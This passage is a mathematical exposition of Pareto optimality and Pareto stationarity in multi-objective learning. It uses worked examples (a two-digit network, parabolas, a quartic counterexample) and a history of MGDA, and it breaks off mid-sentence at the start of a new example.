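# Pareto optimality and Pareto stationarity in multi-objective learning, and why choosing one solution takes preferences

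## Dominance, the Pareto front and local Pareto optimality

Multi-objective optimization tries to minimize several functions at the same time. With one function, the best solution is the one with the lowest value. With two or more, the best solution for one function is usually poor for another, and often no solution is best for all of them. Pareto optimality is the standard replacement for "best". A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves on it in one function without being worse in another.

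Pareto optimality comes from economics, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to models with several objectives. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, give the examples of a vision system that must label the parts of an image and estimate depth, a classifier that should be both accurate and fair, and a language model that should be both helpful and harmless.

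### One network, two losses

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) describes a network that reads two handwritten digits in one image, one at the top left and the other at the bottom right. Most of the network is a shared encoder that processes the whole image and feeds two output layers, one per digit. Each digit has its own loss, which is small when the network assigns high probability to the correct answer.

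The *parameters* of the network are the adjustable numbers inside it. The version in *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) has 22,350 of them, and the layer sizes imply that 21,330 belong to the shared part and only 510 to each output layer. So nearly every parameter affects both losses, which is how the two tasks can get in each other's way. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters. An *objective* is a function of $\theta$ that training should make small. Here there are two: $f_1(\theta)$, the average loss on the left digit over 60,000 training images, and $f_2(\theta)$, the same for the right digit. (A quantity that ought to be large, such as accuracy, becomes an objective with a minus sign in front.)

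The *gradient* of an objective at $\theta$ is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the objective rises fastest, so training takes small steps in the opposite direction. An objective is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. When an objective is convex, a point that is lowest in its neighbourhood is lowest everywhere. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and much of what follows depends on this.

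### Dominance

Suppose that five training runs produce five networks with these losses (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 | Networks that dominate it | Pareto optimal? | Weakly Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | none | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | 2 | none | yes | yes |
| C | 4 | 1 | none | yes | yes |
| D | 3 | 3 | B | no | no |
| E | 1 | 5 | A | no | yes |

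One solution *dominates* another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it has the lower loss on both tasks. A dominates E because they tie on task 1 and A has the lower loss on task 2. Dominance does not rank the other eight of the ten possible pairs. For example, A has a lower loss than B on task 1 but a higher loss on task 2.

A solution is *Pareto optimal* if no attainable solution dominates it. In the table, A, B and C are Pareto optimal. D is not, because B dominates it, even though A and C do not.

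The word "attainable" matters because Pareto optimality is always relative to a set of solutions, as Emmerich and Deutz (2024) stress in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*. B is Pareto optimal among these five networks, but a sixth run with losses (2, 1) would dominate B, C and D. A finite search therefore produces only a provisional list, which *Handling of constraints in multiobjective blackbox optimization* (2022) calls a "Pareto set approximation".

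A solution is *weakly Pareto optimal* if no attainable solution is strictly better on every objective. No network in the table has a task 1 loss below 1, so none beats network E on both tasks, and E is weakly Pareto optimal. D is not, because B beats it on both. Every Pareto optimal solution is also weakly Pareto optimal, but the reverse is false, since E is not Pareto optimal.

E is plainly a bad network to ship, given that A costs nothing extra. The weak notion stays in use because it is often all that a method can guarantee. Yin (2025), in *Point Convergence Analysis of the Accelerated Gradient Method for Multiobjective Optimization*, notes that many algorithms reach only weakly Pareto optimal solutions even when the objectives are convex. Yin measures how far a solution $x$ falls short with the function

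$$u_0(x) = \sup_{z}\, \min_i \big(f_i(x) - f_i(z)\big).$$

For each rival $z$, we find the smallest margin by which $z$ beats $x$ on any objective, which is negative if $z$ is worse on at least one. The largest of these margins over all rivals is $u_0(x)$. For D, the largest margin comes from B, which is better by 1 on both tasks, so $u_0 = 1$. For E, it comes from A, which ties with E on task 1, so $u_0 = 0$. The function is zero exactly at the weakly Pareto optimal solutions, so it does not distinguish E from A.

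Cases like E cannot occur when every objective is strictly convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points on its graph lies strictly above the graph except at the endpoints. Suppose $y$ dominates $x$. At their midpoint, each objective is strictly below the average of its values at $x$ and $y$, and that average is no higher than the objective's value at $x$. The midpoint is therefore strictly better than $x$ on every objective, so $x$ is not weakly Pareto optimal.

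### The Pareto set, the Pareto front and the ideal point

The *Pareto set* is the set of Pareto optimal parameters, and the *Pareto front* is the set of objective values that those parameters produce. For the digit network, the Pareto set is in a parameter space with 22,350 dimensions, while the front is in an objective space with two. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) uses the terms this way for the task losses of one network. In the table above, the front consists of (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1).

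Several points of the Pareto set can map to the same point of the front. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, together with their connections, gives a different $\theta$ with identical losses. Emmerich and Deutz note that with $m$ objectives the front has at most $m-1$ dimensions, however large the parameter space, so for two tasks it is at most a curve in the plane.

The simplest example with a continuous range of solutions has a single parameter $x$ and two parabolas:

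$$f_1(x) = x^2, \qquad f_2(x) = (x-2)^2.$$

The objectives $x^2$ and $(x-2)^2$ have their minima at $x=0$ and $x=2$. Glasmachers (2018), in *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems*, credits a pair of this kind to Schaffer and thinks it is probably the earliest quadratic test problem with two objectives. To the left of 0, a small step to the right lowers both objectives, and to the right of 2, a small step to the left does, so any Pareto optimal point must lie in $[0, 2]$. Now suppose $x$ is in this interval and some $y$ is no worse on either objective. Then $y^2 \le x^2$ gives $y \le x$, and $(y-2)^2 \le (x-2)^2$ gives $y \ge x$. So $y = x$, nothing dominates $x$, and the Pareto set is exactly $[0, 2]$.

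The front follows in one line. On that interval $\sqrt{f_1} = x$ and $\sqrt{f_2} = 2 - x$, and therefore

$$\sqrt{f_1} + \sqrt{f_2} = 2.$$

The curve runs from (0, 4) at $x=0$ through (1, 1) at $x=1$ to (4, 0) at $x=2$ and bends toward the origin.

This example largely carries over to more general problems. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (Toure, Auger and colleagues, 2018) studies pairs of bowl-shaped quadratic functions with any number of parameters. If the two bowls have the same shape up to scale, the Pareto set is the straight segment between their lowest points, and the front is the same curve as in this example apart from the units on the axes. If the shapes differ, the Pareto set is a smooth curved path between the two lowest points, but the front still bows toward the origin.

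The *ideal point* is the point in the space of objective values that combines the best value of each objective taken alone. For the parabolas it is (0, 0), which no $x$ attains because the first objective is zero only at $x=0$ and the second only at $x=2$. For the five networks it is (1, 1). The ideal point bounds the front from below. If a solution attained it, that solution would be at least as good as every other on every objective, and the front would be that single point. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, call it the utopia point and note that conflict between the objectives generally makes it unattainable.

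The *nadir point* collects the worst value of each objective on the front. It is (4, 4) in both examples. E's loss of 5 does not count because E is not on the front. The ideal point can be found by minimising each objective separately, but the nadir point depends on the front itself, which makes it awkward to compute when there are more than two objectives.

### Local Pareto optimality

All the definitions so far compare a solution with every other attainable solution. Training cannot make that comparison because it moves through parameter space in small steps and uses only local information, so a weaker property is often the relevant one. A solution $\theta$ is *locally Pareto optimal* if there is a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that no $\theta'$ closer to $\theta$ than $\epsilon$ in parameter space dominates $\theta$.

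For convex objectives the distinction is idle. Suppose some faraway $y$ dominates $x$, and walk a small fraction $t$ of the way from $x$ to $y$. Convexity gives

$$f_i\big(x + t(y-x)\big) \le (1-t)\,f_i(x) + t\,f_i(y) \le f_i(x)$$

for every objective, and the last step is strict wherever $y$ is strictly better. So there are dominating points arbitrarily close to $x$, and $x$ was not even locally Pareto optimal. A local check is then as good as a global one.

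Without convexity the argument breaks at the first inequality. Give each parabola a second, slightly higher valley ten units to the right:

$$f_1(x) = \min\{x^2,\ (x-10)^2+1\}, \qquad f_2(x) = \min\{(x-2)^2,\ (x-12)^2+1\}.$$

The Pareto set is still $[0, 2]$, but every point of $[10, 12]$ is now also locally Pareto optimal. At $x = 11$ the losses are (2, 2), and no small step lowers one without raising the other, even though $x = 1$ gives (1, 1). The losses on $[10, 12]$ form a local front, which is the true front with 1 added to each loss.

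The third and worst stretch of locally Pareto optimal points lies strictly between $x = 5.05$ and $x = 7.05$. As $x$ increases there, the first objective is already falling toward its right-hand minimum while the second is still rising from its left-hand minimum, so every small step improves one and worsens the other. At $x = 6$, the losses are (17, 16), yet the point is locally Pareto optimal. Local Pareto optimality does not bound how much a longer step could gain, and it does not require either objective to be near a minimum.

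*One-parameter Filled Function Method for Non-convex Multi-objective Optimization Problems* (2026) states that convex problems have a single global front, while non-convex ones may have several local fronts. Neural network losses are non-convex, so Celik and colleagues define their targets locally. Gradients cannot in general certify even local Pareto optimality, but they can be used to check directly a necessary first-order condition for it, called Pareto stationarity.

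The earliest definitions were also local. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Ysidro Edgeworth looked for the agreements between two traders from which no "infinitely small step" benefits both. For a single variable, he found that these agreements fill the interval between the two traders' preferred points, which corresponds to $[0, 2]$ in the parabola example. Vilfredo Pareto's 1906 definition, which Ehrgott (2012) quotes in full in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, likewise concerns moving "very slightly" from a position. The global version and the name came later. Ehrgott also lists efficient, nondominated, noninferior and admissible as synonyms for Pareto optimal.

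### Non-convex objectives and non-convex fronts

"Non-convex" can describe an objective, which is a function of the parameters, or a front, which is a shape in the space of objective values, and people confuse the two uses. With two objectives, a front is convex if it bows toward the ideal point, as it does for the parabolas, and concave if it bows away from it. Fronts can also mix the two shapes or consist of separate pieces.

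The difference shows up as soon as someone changes the units of the losses. Toure and colleagues prove that putting each objective through a strictly increasing function leaves the Pareto set exactly as it was. Such a function never reverses a comparison, and dominance consists of nothing but comparisons. The front does change, since its coordinates are the transformed values. Glasmachers uses this to produce three shapes of front, convex, straight and concave, by raising the distance from each objective's best point to different powers. Applied to the example with best points at 0 and 2:

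| Each objective is | Front | Halfway between the front's two ends | Losses at $x = 1$ | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the squared distance | $\sqrt{f_1}+\sqrt{f_2}=2$ | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | convex |
| the distance | $f_1+f_2=2$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | straight line |
| the square root of the distance | $f_1^2+f_2^2=2$ | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | concave |

The Pareto set is $[0, 2]$ in every row. With squared distances, each loss at the middle solution is half the average of its values at the two extremes. With square roots of the distances, it is higher than that average.

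The Fonseca–Fleming functions, a well-known test problem, work the same way. *Multi-Objective Constrained Optimization for Energy Applications via Tree Ensembles* (2021) uses them as the concave example, alongside Schaffer's convex one. Each function is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to one of two fixed points. This increases with the squared distance, so the Pareto set is again the segment between the two points. The middle of the segment has losses of about (0.63, 0.63), which are higher than the (0.49, 0.49) halfway between the front's ends, so the front bulges outward there.

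If every objective is convex and every parameter setting is allowed, the front cannot bulge, because the setting halfway between any two Pareto optimal settings has losses no greater than the averages of theirs. So a bulging front means that at least one objective is non-convex. But non-convex objectives can also have a convex front. The pair with two valleys each still has the front $\sqrt{f_1}+\sqrt{f_2}=2$, yet a training run that starts at $x = 6$ and accepts only small steps that increase neither loss gets stuck at losses of (17, 16).

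## Pareto stationarity as a first-order condition

At $x=6$ in the example with two valleys per objective, the first loss has slope $-8$ and the second has slope $8$, so the equal-weight average of the slopes is zero. Pareto stationarity extends this cancellation to any number of objectives and parameters. A parameter setting $\theta$ is *Pareto stationary* for the objectives $f_1,\dots,f_m$ if there are weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ with

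$$\lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i \nabla f_i(\theta) = 0.$$

With a single objective, the only possible weight is 1, and the condition becomes $\nabla f(\theta)=0$, the usual first-order condition for a minimum. Some authors, including Yin, call Pareto stationary points *Pareto critical*. The condition uses only the gradients at $\theta$, so the objectives must be differentiable there. The proofs below assume that the objectives are continuously differentiable.

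### The geometry

If we draw each gradient as an arrow from the origin, the weighted averages of the arrows fill the *convex hull* of their tips, which is a line segment for two gradients and usually a triangle for three. The point is Pareto stationary exactly when this hull contains the origin.

For two objectives, that happens only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. With three objectives, no two gradients need to be opposed. The gradients $(2,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ average to zero with a weight of $1/3$ each, yet any two objectives could improve together, so checking the objectives in pairs is not enough.

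*Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs* (Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri, 2014) recommends drawing the objectives' gradients as arrows from the origin as a quick check in two or three dimensions. If every arrow lies strictly on one side of some line or plane through the origin, the point is not Pareto stationary.

### Why stationarity means that no direction improves everything

The dot product $\nabla f_i(\theta)\cdot v$ is the slope of objective $i$ in the direction $v$. A *common descent direction* is a $v$ for which all $m$ of these slopes are negative. A point is Pareto stationary if and only if it has no common descent direction.

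One half of the proof is short. Suppose the weights exist, and take any direction $v$. Then

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \big(\nabla f_i(\theta)\cdot v\big) = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla f_i(\theta)\Big)\cdot v = 0.$$

A weighted average of strictly negative numbers is strictly negative, so the slopes cannot all be negative.

For the other half, suppose that the hull does not contain the origin. We need to produce a common descent direction. The hull is closed and bounded, so it has a point $g^*$ nearest the origin, and $g^*$ is not zero. Let $p$ be any point of the hull. The whole segment from $g^*$ to $p$ lies in the hull, so nothing on it is closer to the origin than $g^*$. For every $t$ between 0 and 1,

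$$\|g^*\|^2 \le \|g^* + t(p-g^*)\|^2 = \|g^*\|^2 + 2t\, g^*\cdot(p-g^*) + t^2\|p-g^*\|^2.$$

Subtract $\|g^*\|^2$ from both sides, divide by $t$ and let $t$ shrink to zero. What remains is $g^*\cdot p \ge \|g^*\|^2$. Each gradient is itself a point of the hull, so the direction $v=-g^*$ satisfies

$$\nabla f_i(\theta)\cdot v \le -\|g^*\|^2 < 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

This is a separating-hyperplane argument, since the plane through $g^*$ and perpendicular to it separates the hull from the origin. Attouch, Garrigos and Goudou (2014), in *A Dynamic Gradient Approach to Pareto Optimization with Nonsmooth Convex Objective Functions*, prove the same inequality and note that for two objectives it reduces to a statement about the angles of a triangle.

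For example, if the gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the shortest vector in the hull is $(0.4, 0.8)$, with weights $1/5$ and $4/5$. Its dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so a small step $t(-0.4,-0.8)$ lowers both objectives by about $0.8t$.

*Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2026) uses a shorter argument based on Gordan's theorem, a result on linear inequalities. For any matrix $A$, either some $v$ makes every entry of $Av$ negative, or some non-zero $y$ with no negative entries satisfies $A^\top y=0$, but not both. If the rows of $A$ are the gradients, such a $v$ is a common descent direction, and dividing such a $y$ by the sum of its entries gives the weights.

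### Every Pareto optimal point passes the test

Call a point *locally weakly Pareto optimal* if no point in some neighbourhood of it is strictly better on every objective. Every such point is Pareto stationary. To see why, suppose $\theta$ is not stationary, so that it has a common descent direction $v$. By the definition of the gradient,

$$f_i(\theta+tv) = f_i(\theta) + t\,\nabla f_i(\theta)\cdot v + r_i(t), \qquad \frac{r_i(t)}{t}\to 0 \text{ as } t\to 0.$$

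The middle term is negative and, for small enough $t$, outweighs the remainder. There are finitely many objectives, so one small $t$ works for all of them. Points arbitrarily close to $\theta$ are then strictly better on every objective, so $\theta$ is not locally weakly Pareto optimal.

Pareto optimal, weakly Pareto optimal and locally Pareto optimal points are all locally weakly Pareto optimal, so they are all Pareto stationary. A gradient-based search limited to stationary points therefore never rules out a solution that someone might want.

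The proof assumes that $\theta$ can move in the direction $v$. If the two-parabola example is restricted to $x\ge 3$, then $x=3$ dominates every other allowed point, but the slopes there are 6 and 2, so no weighted average of them is zero. Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, study the analogous failure for equality constraints. They instead require that no direction permitted by the constraints is a common descent direction. They also warn that adding multiples of the constraints' gradients to the weighted sum, the obvious fix, does not always describe these points correctly. Ordinary network training puts no constraints on the parameters, so the simple definition applies.

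### The weights come from the point

For the parabolas $f_1=x^2$ and $f_2=(x-2)^2$, the slopes are $2x$ and $2(x-2)$. Write $\lambda$ for the weight on $f_1$ and set the weighted average to zero:

$$2\lambda x + 2(1-\lambda)(x-2) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1-\frac{x}{2}.$$

This lies between 0 and 1 exactly when $x$ is in $[0,2]$, so the stationary points are the Pareto set.

| $x$ | Slope of $f_1$ | Slope of $f_2$ | Weight on $f_1$ | Weight on $f_2$ | Losses |
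|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 1 | 0 | (0, 4) |
| 0.5 | 1 | −3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | (0.25, 2.25) |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1, 1) |
| 1.5 | 3 | −1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | (2.25, 0.25) |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (4, 0) |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | none | none | (9, 1) |

The weights come from the slopes of the objectives at a given point, not from anyone's judgment of how much each objective matters. At $x=0.5$, a small step to the right raises $f_1$ by 1 per unit of distance and lowers $f_2$ by 3, and the weights $3/4$ and $1/4$ make these changes cancel. Someone who cares three times as much about a unit of $f_1$ as about a unit of $f_2$ would find $x=0.5$ the best point, but the same calculation gives different weights at every other point of the Pareto set.

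The weights also depend on the objectives' units. Multiplying $f_1$ by 10 changes the slopes at $x=0.5$ to 10 and −3, so the weight on $f_1$ falls from 0.75 to $3/13$, or about 0.23. The solution is still stationary, because multiplying a gradient by 10 does not change its direction. The Pareto set also stays the same, and *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) shows that this holds for problems with constraints too.

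A Pareto stationary point need not be stationary for any single objective. At $x=1$ both parabolas are steep, but their slopes average to zero. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026), on objectives ranked by priority, calls such points "conflict equilibria" and contrasts them with points where every objective is stationary separately. The parabolas have no point of the second kind because their slopes are never both zero.

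### When the condition is sufficient

Suppose every objective is convex and $\theta$ is stationary with weights $\lambda_i$. Then the weighted sum $f_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i f_i$ is convex and its gradient at $\theta$ is zero, so $\theta$ globally minimizes $f_\lambda$. If some $y$ were strictly better than $\theta$ on every objective, then $f_\lambda(y)$ would be less than $f_\lambda(\theta)$, which is impossible. So $\theta$ is weakly Pareto optimal.

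The argument does not give full Pareto optimality, because some weights may be zero. An objective with zero weight might still have room to improve at no cost to the others, as with network E in the earlier table. Either of two extra assumptions closes this loophole:

- If every weight is positive, any $y$ that dominates $\theta$ has a strictly lower weighted sum, which is again impossible.
- If every objective is strictly convex, the earlier midpoint argument applies, and every weakly Pareto optimal point is Pareto optimal.

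Attouch and colleagues prove the convex and strictly convex cases, and *Multiobjective Balanced Gradient Flow* (2025) states both, along with the necessity result, in one lemma. The proof fails for neural networks because a point with zero gradient need not be a global minimum. In the two-valley example, the equal-weight sum has zero slope at $x=6$, but its value there is 16.5, compared with 1 at $x=1$.

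### The stationarity gap

A training run almost never lands exactly on a stationary point, so researchers measure how nearly the gradients cancel. The *stationarity gap* is the length of the shortest vector in the hull:

$$\mathcal{G}(\theta) = \min_{\lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1}\ \Big\|\sum_i \lambda_i\nabla f_i(\theta)\Big\| = \|g^*\|.$$

The gap is zero exactly at the stationary points, and with one objective it is the ordinary gradient norm. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) note in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* that it is also continuous. So if a training run converges to a point while its gap shrinks to zero, that point must be stationary.

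The gap $\|g^*\|$ is also the best available rate of descent, per unit of distance, for whichever objective falls most slowly. For any direction $d$ of length 1, the largest of the slopes $\nabla f_i\cdot d$ is at least their weighted average $g^*\cdot d$, which is at least $-\|g^*\|$. So no direction can make every objective fall faster than $\|g^*\|$, and the direction of $-g^*$ achieves that rate. For the gradients $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the gap is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89.

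With convex objectives, a small gap also limits what a distant rival can offer. Let $\lambda$ be the weights of $g^*$ and let $z$ be any other setting. The smallest margin by which $z$ beats $\theta$ is at most the weighted average of the margins, and convexity bounds that average:

$$\min_i\big(f_i(\theta)-f_i(z)\big) \le f_\lambda(\theta)-f_\lambda(z) \le g^*\cdot(\theta-z) \le \mathcal{G}(\theta)\,\|\theta-z\|.$$

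With a gap of 0.01, no setting within distance 10 can improve every objective by more than 0.1. Sampaio uses this reasoning to bound $u_0$, the largest improvement available on all objectives at once. If every objective also curves upward at a rate of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction, then $u_0\le\mathcal{G}^2/(2\mu)$. The parabolas have $\mu=2$, and at $x=3$ the gap is 2, so the bound is 1. Moving to $x=2$ lowers the losses from (9, 1) to (4, 0), which improves both by at least 1.

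Even in the convex case, a small gap doesn't rule out improving one objective without worsening the others. The hull contains every gradient, so the gap is at most the length of the shortest one. At $x=-0.05$ the slopes of the parabolas are −0.1 and −4.1, so the gap is only 0.1, but moving to $x=0.05$ leaves $f_1$ unchanged and lowers $f_2$ by 0.4. If one gradient is zero, the point is stationary however poor the other objectives are. *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu and Yu, 2025) proposes a refined condition for problems in which some objectives depend on only some of the parameters, as in a network with a separate output layer for each task.

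For non-convex objectives, the gap gives no such bound: it is zero even at $x=6$ in the two-valley example.

Gaps reported in different papers may not be directly comparable. Dividing every loss by 1,000 divides the gap by 1,000 without changing the solutions. Sampaio uses the length itself, while Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *STIMULUS*, put their threshold on its square, so a threshold of 0.01 there allows a gap of 0.1. The gap also depends on the data used to compute it. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) defines its measure on the training sample, and a point that is stationary for the training losses need not be stationary for the expected losses on new data.

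### Why researchers settle for stationarity

Pareto optimality requires "global comparisons over the feasible set", while first-order conditions are tractable (*An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization*, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both state that finding Pareto optimal points of non-convex problems is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance in polynomial time. This is because, when all $m$ objectives are copies of one function, the Pareto optimal points are that function's global minima, which makes the problem at least as hard as globally minimizing a single non-convex function. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that good solutions are hard to find for the networks people actually train.

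Checking stationarity takes little computation by comparison. It requires one gradient per objective, the dot products between them, and a small minimization over the $m$ weights. The two-digit network requires two gradients of 22,350 numbers each, three dot products and one unknown weight. The number of parameters affects the computation needed for the gradients but not the size of the minimization.

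### Where the condition came from

Albert Tucker presented joint work with Harold Kuhn in Berkeley in the summer of 1950. The published version, *Nonlinear Programming*, is famous for its conditions on the optimum of one function under inequality constraints. William Karush had already proved that theorem in an unpublished 1939 master's thesis, and Fritz John had published almost the same result in 1948 (Kjeldsen, 2000, *A Contextualized Historical Analysis of the Kuhn–Tucker Theorem in Nonlinear Programming*).

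A later section of Kuhn and Tucker's paper covers maximizing several functions at once. It characterizes what they call "proper" solutions by a weighted sum with strictly positive weights, which they interpret as prices. Their example is to maximize $x$ and $2x-x^2$ for $x\ge 0$. Every $x\ge 1$ is Pareto optimal, but at $x=1$ the slopes are 1 and 0, so their weighted sum is zero only if the first weight is zero. Kuhn and Tucker exclude this point, arguing that most people would accept a second-order loss in one function for a first-order gain in the other. The modern definition of Pareto stationarity allows zero weights, so it includes this point.

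The condition became a subject of study in its own right in the 1970s. Smale's *Global Analysis and Economics* introduced the "critical Pareto set" as the counterpart, for several functions, of the critical points of one. Attouch and colleagues report that Smale, Cornet and Henry studied continuous movement along the shortest-vector direction as a model of how an economy allocates resources. Hu and colleagues trace the present form of the theorem, in which the condition is necessary in general and sufficient under convexity, to a 1980 article by Mukai.

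Fliege and Svaiter (2000), in *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, then built a descent method on the condition. It needs no weights or ranking of the objectives and converges to points that satisfy first-order necessary conditions for Pareto optimality. Liu and Vicente (2021), in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*, point out that without weights, nobody knows in advance which point of the front the method will move toward.

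Jean-Antoine Désidéri, working on engineering design, developed the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which also steps against the shortest vector in the hull. The abstract of his 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, describes a phase in which all criteria improve until the design reaches the Pareto set. His 2012 article, *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, proves convergence to a "Pareto-stationary" design point. This is a weaker claim than reaching the Pareto set, and the correct one for non-convex criteria. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, the 2018 paper with the two-digit network, brought MGDA into multi-task learning, along with Pareto stationarity as the standard target for convergence proofs.

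## Why a Pareto stationary point need not be Pareto optimal

In the two-valley example, a training run can stop at a Pareto stationary point that is far from Pareto optimal but still locally Pareto optimal. Some stationary points are not even locally Pareto optimal. The following pair of objectives has stationary points of both kinds:

$$f_1(x)=3x^4-4x^3-12x^2,\qquad f_2(x)=(x-3)^2.$$

The first objective has slope $12x(x-2)(x+1)$, so it has a local minimum at $x=-1$, a local maximum at $x=0$ and its global minimum at $x=2$. The second has slope $2(x-3)$ and a single minimum at $x=3$.

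With one parameter, a point is Pareto stationary exactly when the two slopes have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. To the left of 3 the second slope is negative, so a point there is stationary when the first slope is positive or zero. To the right of 3 both slopes are positive, so no point there is stationary. The stationary set is therefore $[-1,0] \cup [2,3]$.

| $x$ | Slope of $f_1$ | Slope of $f_2$ | Weight on $f_1$ | Losses | Status |
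|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −96 | −10 | none | (32, 25) | not stationary |
| −1 | 0 | −8 | 1 | (−5, 16) | locally Pareto optimal |
| −0.5 | 7.5 | −7 | 0.48 | (−2.31, 12.25) | locally Pareto optimal |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 1 | (0, 9) | stationary only |
| 0.5 | −13.5 | −5 | none | (−3.31, 6.25) | not stationary |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 | (−32, 1) | Pareto optimal |
| 2.5 | 52.5 | −1 | 0.02 | (−20.31, 0.25) | Pareto optimal |
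| 3 | 144 | 0 | 0 | (27, 0) | Pareto optimal |

Every point of $[2,3]$ is Pareto optimal. Suppose $x$ is in this interval and some $y$ is no worse on either objective. Then $y$ is at least as close to 3 as $x$ is, so it lies between $x$ and $6-x$. The first objective is strictly increasing from 2 onward, so $f_1(y)>f_1(x)$ unless $y=x$. Since $y$ is no worse than $x$ on $f_1$, it must equal $x$.

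No point of $[-1,0]$ is Pareto optimal. On that interval $f_1$ is never below −5 and $f_2$ is never below 9, so $x=2$, with losses (−32, 1), dominates every point in it. Moving from $x=-1$ to $x=2$ lowers $f_1$ by 27 and $f_2$ by 15.

Every point in $[-1,0]$ except $x=0$ is nevertheless locally Pareto optimal. Strictly inside the interval, every small step improves one objective and worsens the other. At $x=-1$, a small step in either direction raises $f_1$.

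### Where a run ends depends on where it starts

Suppose training takes small steps in a common descent direction and stops when there is none. A run that starts at $x=-2$ moves right because both slopes are negative there. The slope of $f_1$ shrinks to zero as the run approaches $x=-1$, where the run stops. A run that starts at $x=0.5$ also moves right, but it stops at $x=2$. With a step size of 0.01, MGDA comes within 0.001 of $x=-1$ after 20 steps from $x=-2$, and within 0.001 of $x=2$ after 47 steps from $x=0.5$.

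A run that starts inside $[-1,0]$ does not move. So with small enough steps, all runs that start at or below zero end at a dominated solution, and all runs that start above zero end at a Pareto optimal one. Longer steps can change this. With a step size of 0.3, MGDA jumps from $x=-2$ to $x=1$ and then to $x=2.2$, which is Pareto optimal.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* has an experiment of this kind with two parameters. The first loss has two local minima, and only one of them also minimizes the second loss. From three starting points, a weighted sum, MGDA and three other gradient balancing methods all stopped at a stationary point where the second loss was still above zero. The paper's own method, which follows the gradient of the first loss as closely as it can while making progress on the second, reached the minimum of both losses every time. This method's search direction is zero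 only where each objective is stationary separately. That helps when such a point exists, but the quartic example has none.

### Stationarity does not guarantee local Pareto optimality

A Pareto stationary point need not be even locally Pareto optimal. The point $x=0$ is stationary, with all the weight on $f_1$, but small steps to the right improve both objectives. Moving to $x=0.1$, for example, changes the losses from (0, 9) to about (−0.12, 8.41). So $x=0$ is not even locally weakly Pareto optimal. This contradicts a common summary of the theory, that stationarity guarantees local but not global Pareto optimality. *Accelerating Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation via Predictive-Gradient Catalysts* (Rahat, Chugh and colleagues, 2026), for example, states that the first-order condition "guarantees only local Pareto efficiency".

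There is still no common descent direction at $x=0$. Near zero, $f_1$ is roughly $-12x^2$, so it improves only at second order, which first-order conditions do not capture. Local Pareto optimality implies stationarity, but the converse is false.

The illustration that Rahat and colleagues use contains a counterexample of its own. Their objectives are

$$f_1=x_1^4-2x_1^2+2x_2^2+1,\qquad f_2=(x_1+0.5)^2+(x_2-2)^2.$$

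At the origin, the gradient of $f_1$ is zero, so the origin is Pareto stationary. Its losses are (1, 4.25). The nearby point $(-0.1, 0)$ has losses of about (0.98, 4.16), which are both lower, so the origin is not Pareto optimal.

*Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) blurs the same distinction. It correctly calls stationarity a necessary condition, but then states that MGDA can converge to a "Pareto local optimum". MGDA stops at any stationary point, whether or not it is a local optimum.

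### One objective's stationary point is enough

The point $x=0$ is stationary regardless of $f_2$. If the gradient of one objective is zero at a point, putting all the weight on that objective satisfies the definition. The point may be a minimum, a saddle point or even a maximum of that objective.

*Reconstructing Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Traffic Flow Modeling* (2025) relies on such points to argue that MGDA can find solutions that weighted sums miss. Its proof considers a point where the first loss has zero gradient and the second does not. No weighted sum is stationary there unless the first loss has all the weight. But such a point need not be a good solution. In the quartic example, $x=0$ fits the same description and is a local maximum of the first objective.

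The most important case in practice is a network that already fits one task perfectly. If that task's loss cannot be negative, then it is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore zero, and the network is Pareto stationary however badly it does on the other tasks. Sometimes stopping there is justified, because any change that helps the other tasks would hurt this one. But a large network can usually fit a task in many ways, and some of them may be much better for the other tasks.

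Consider two parameters and the objectives

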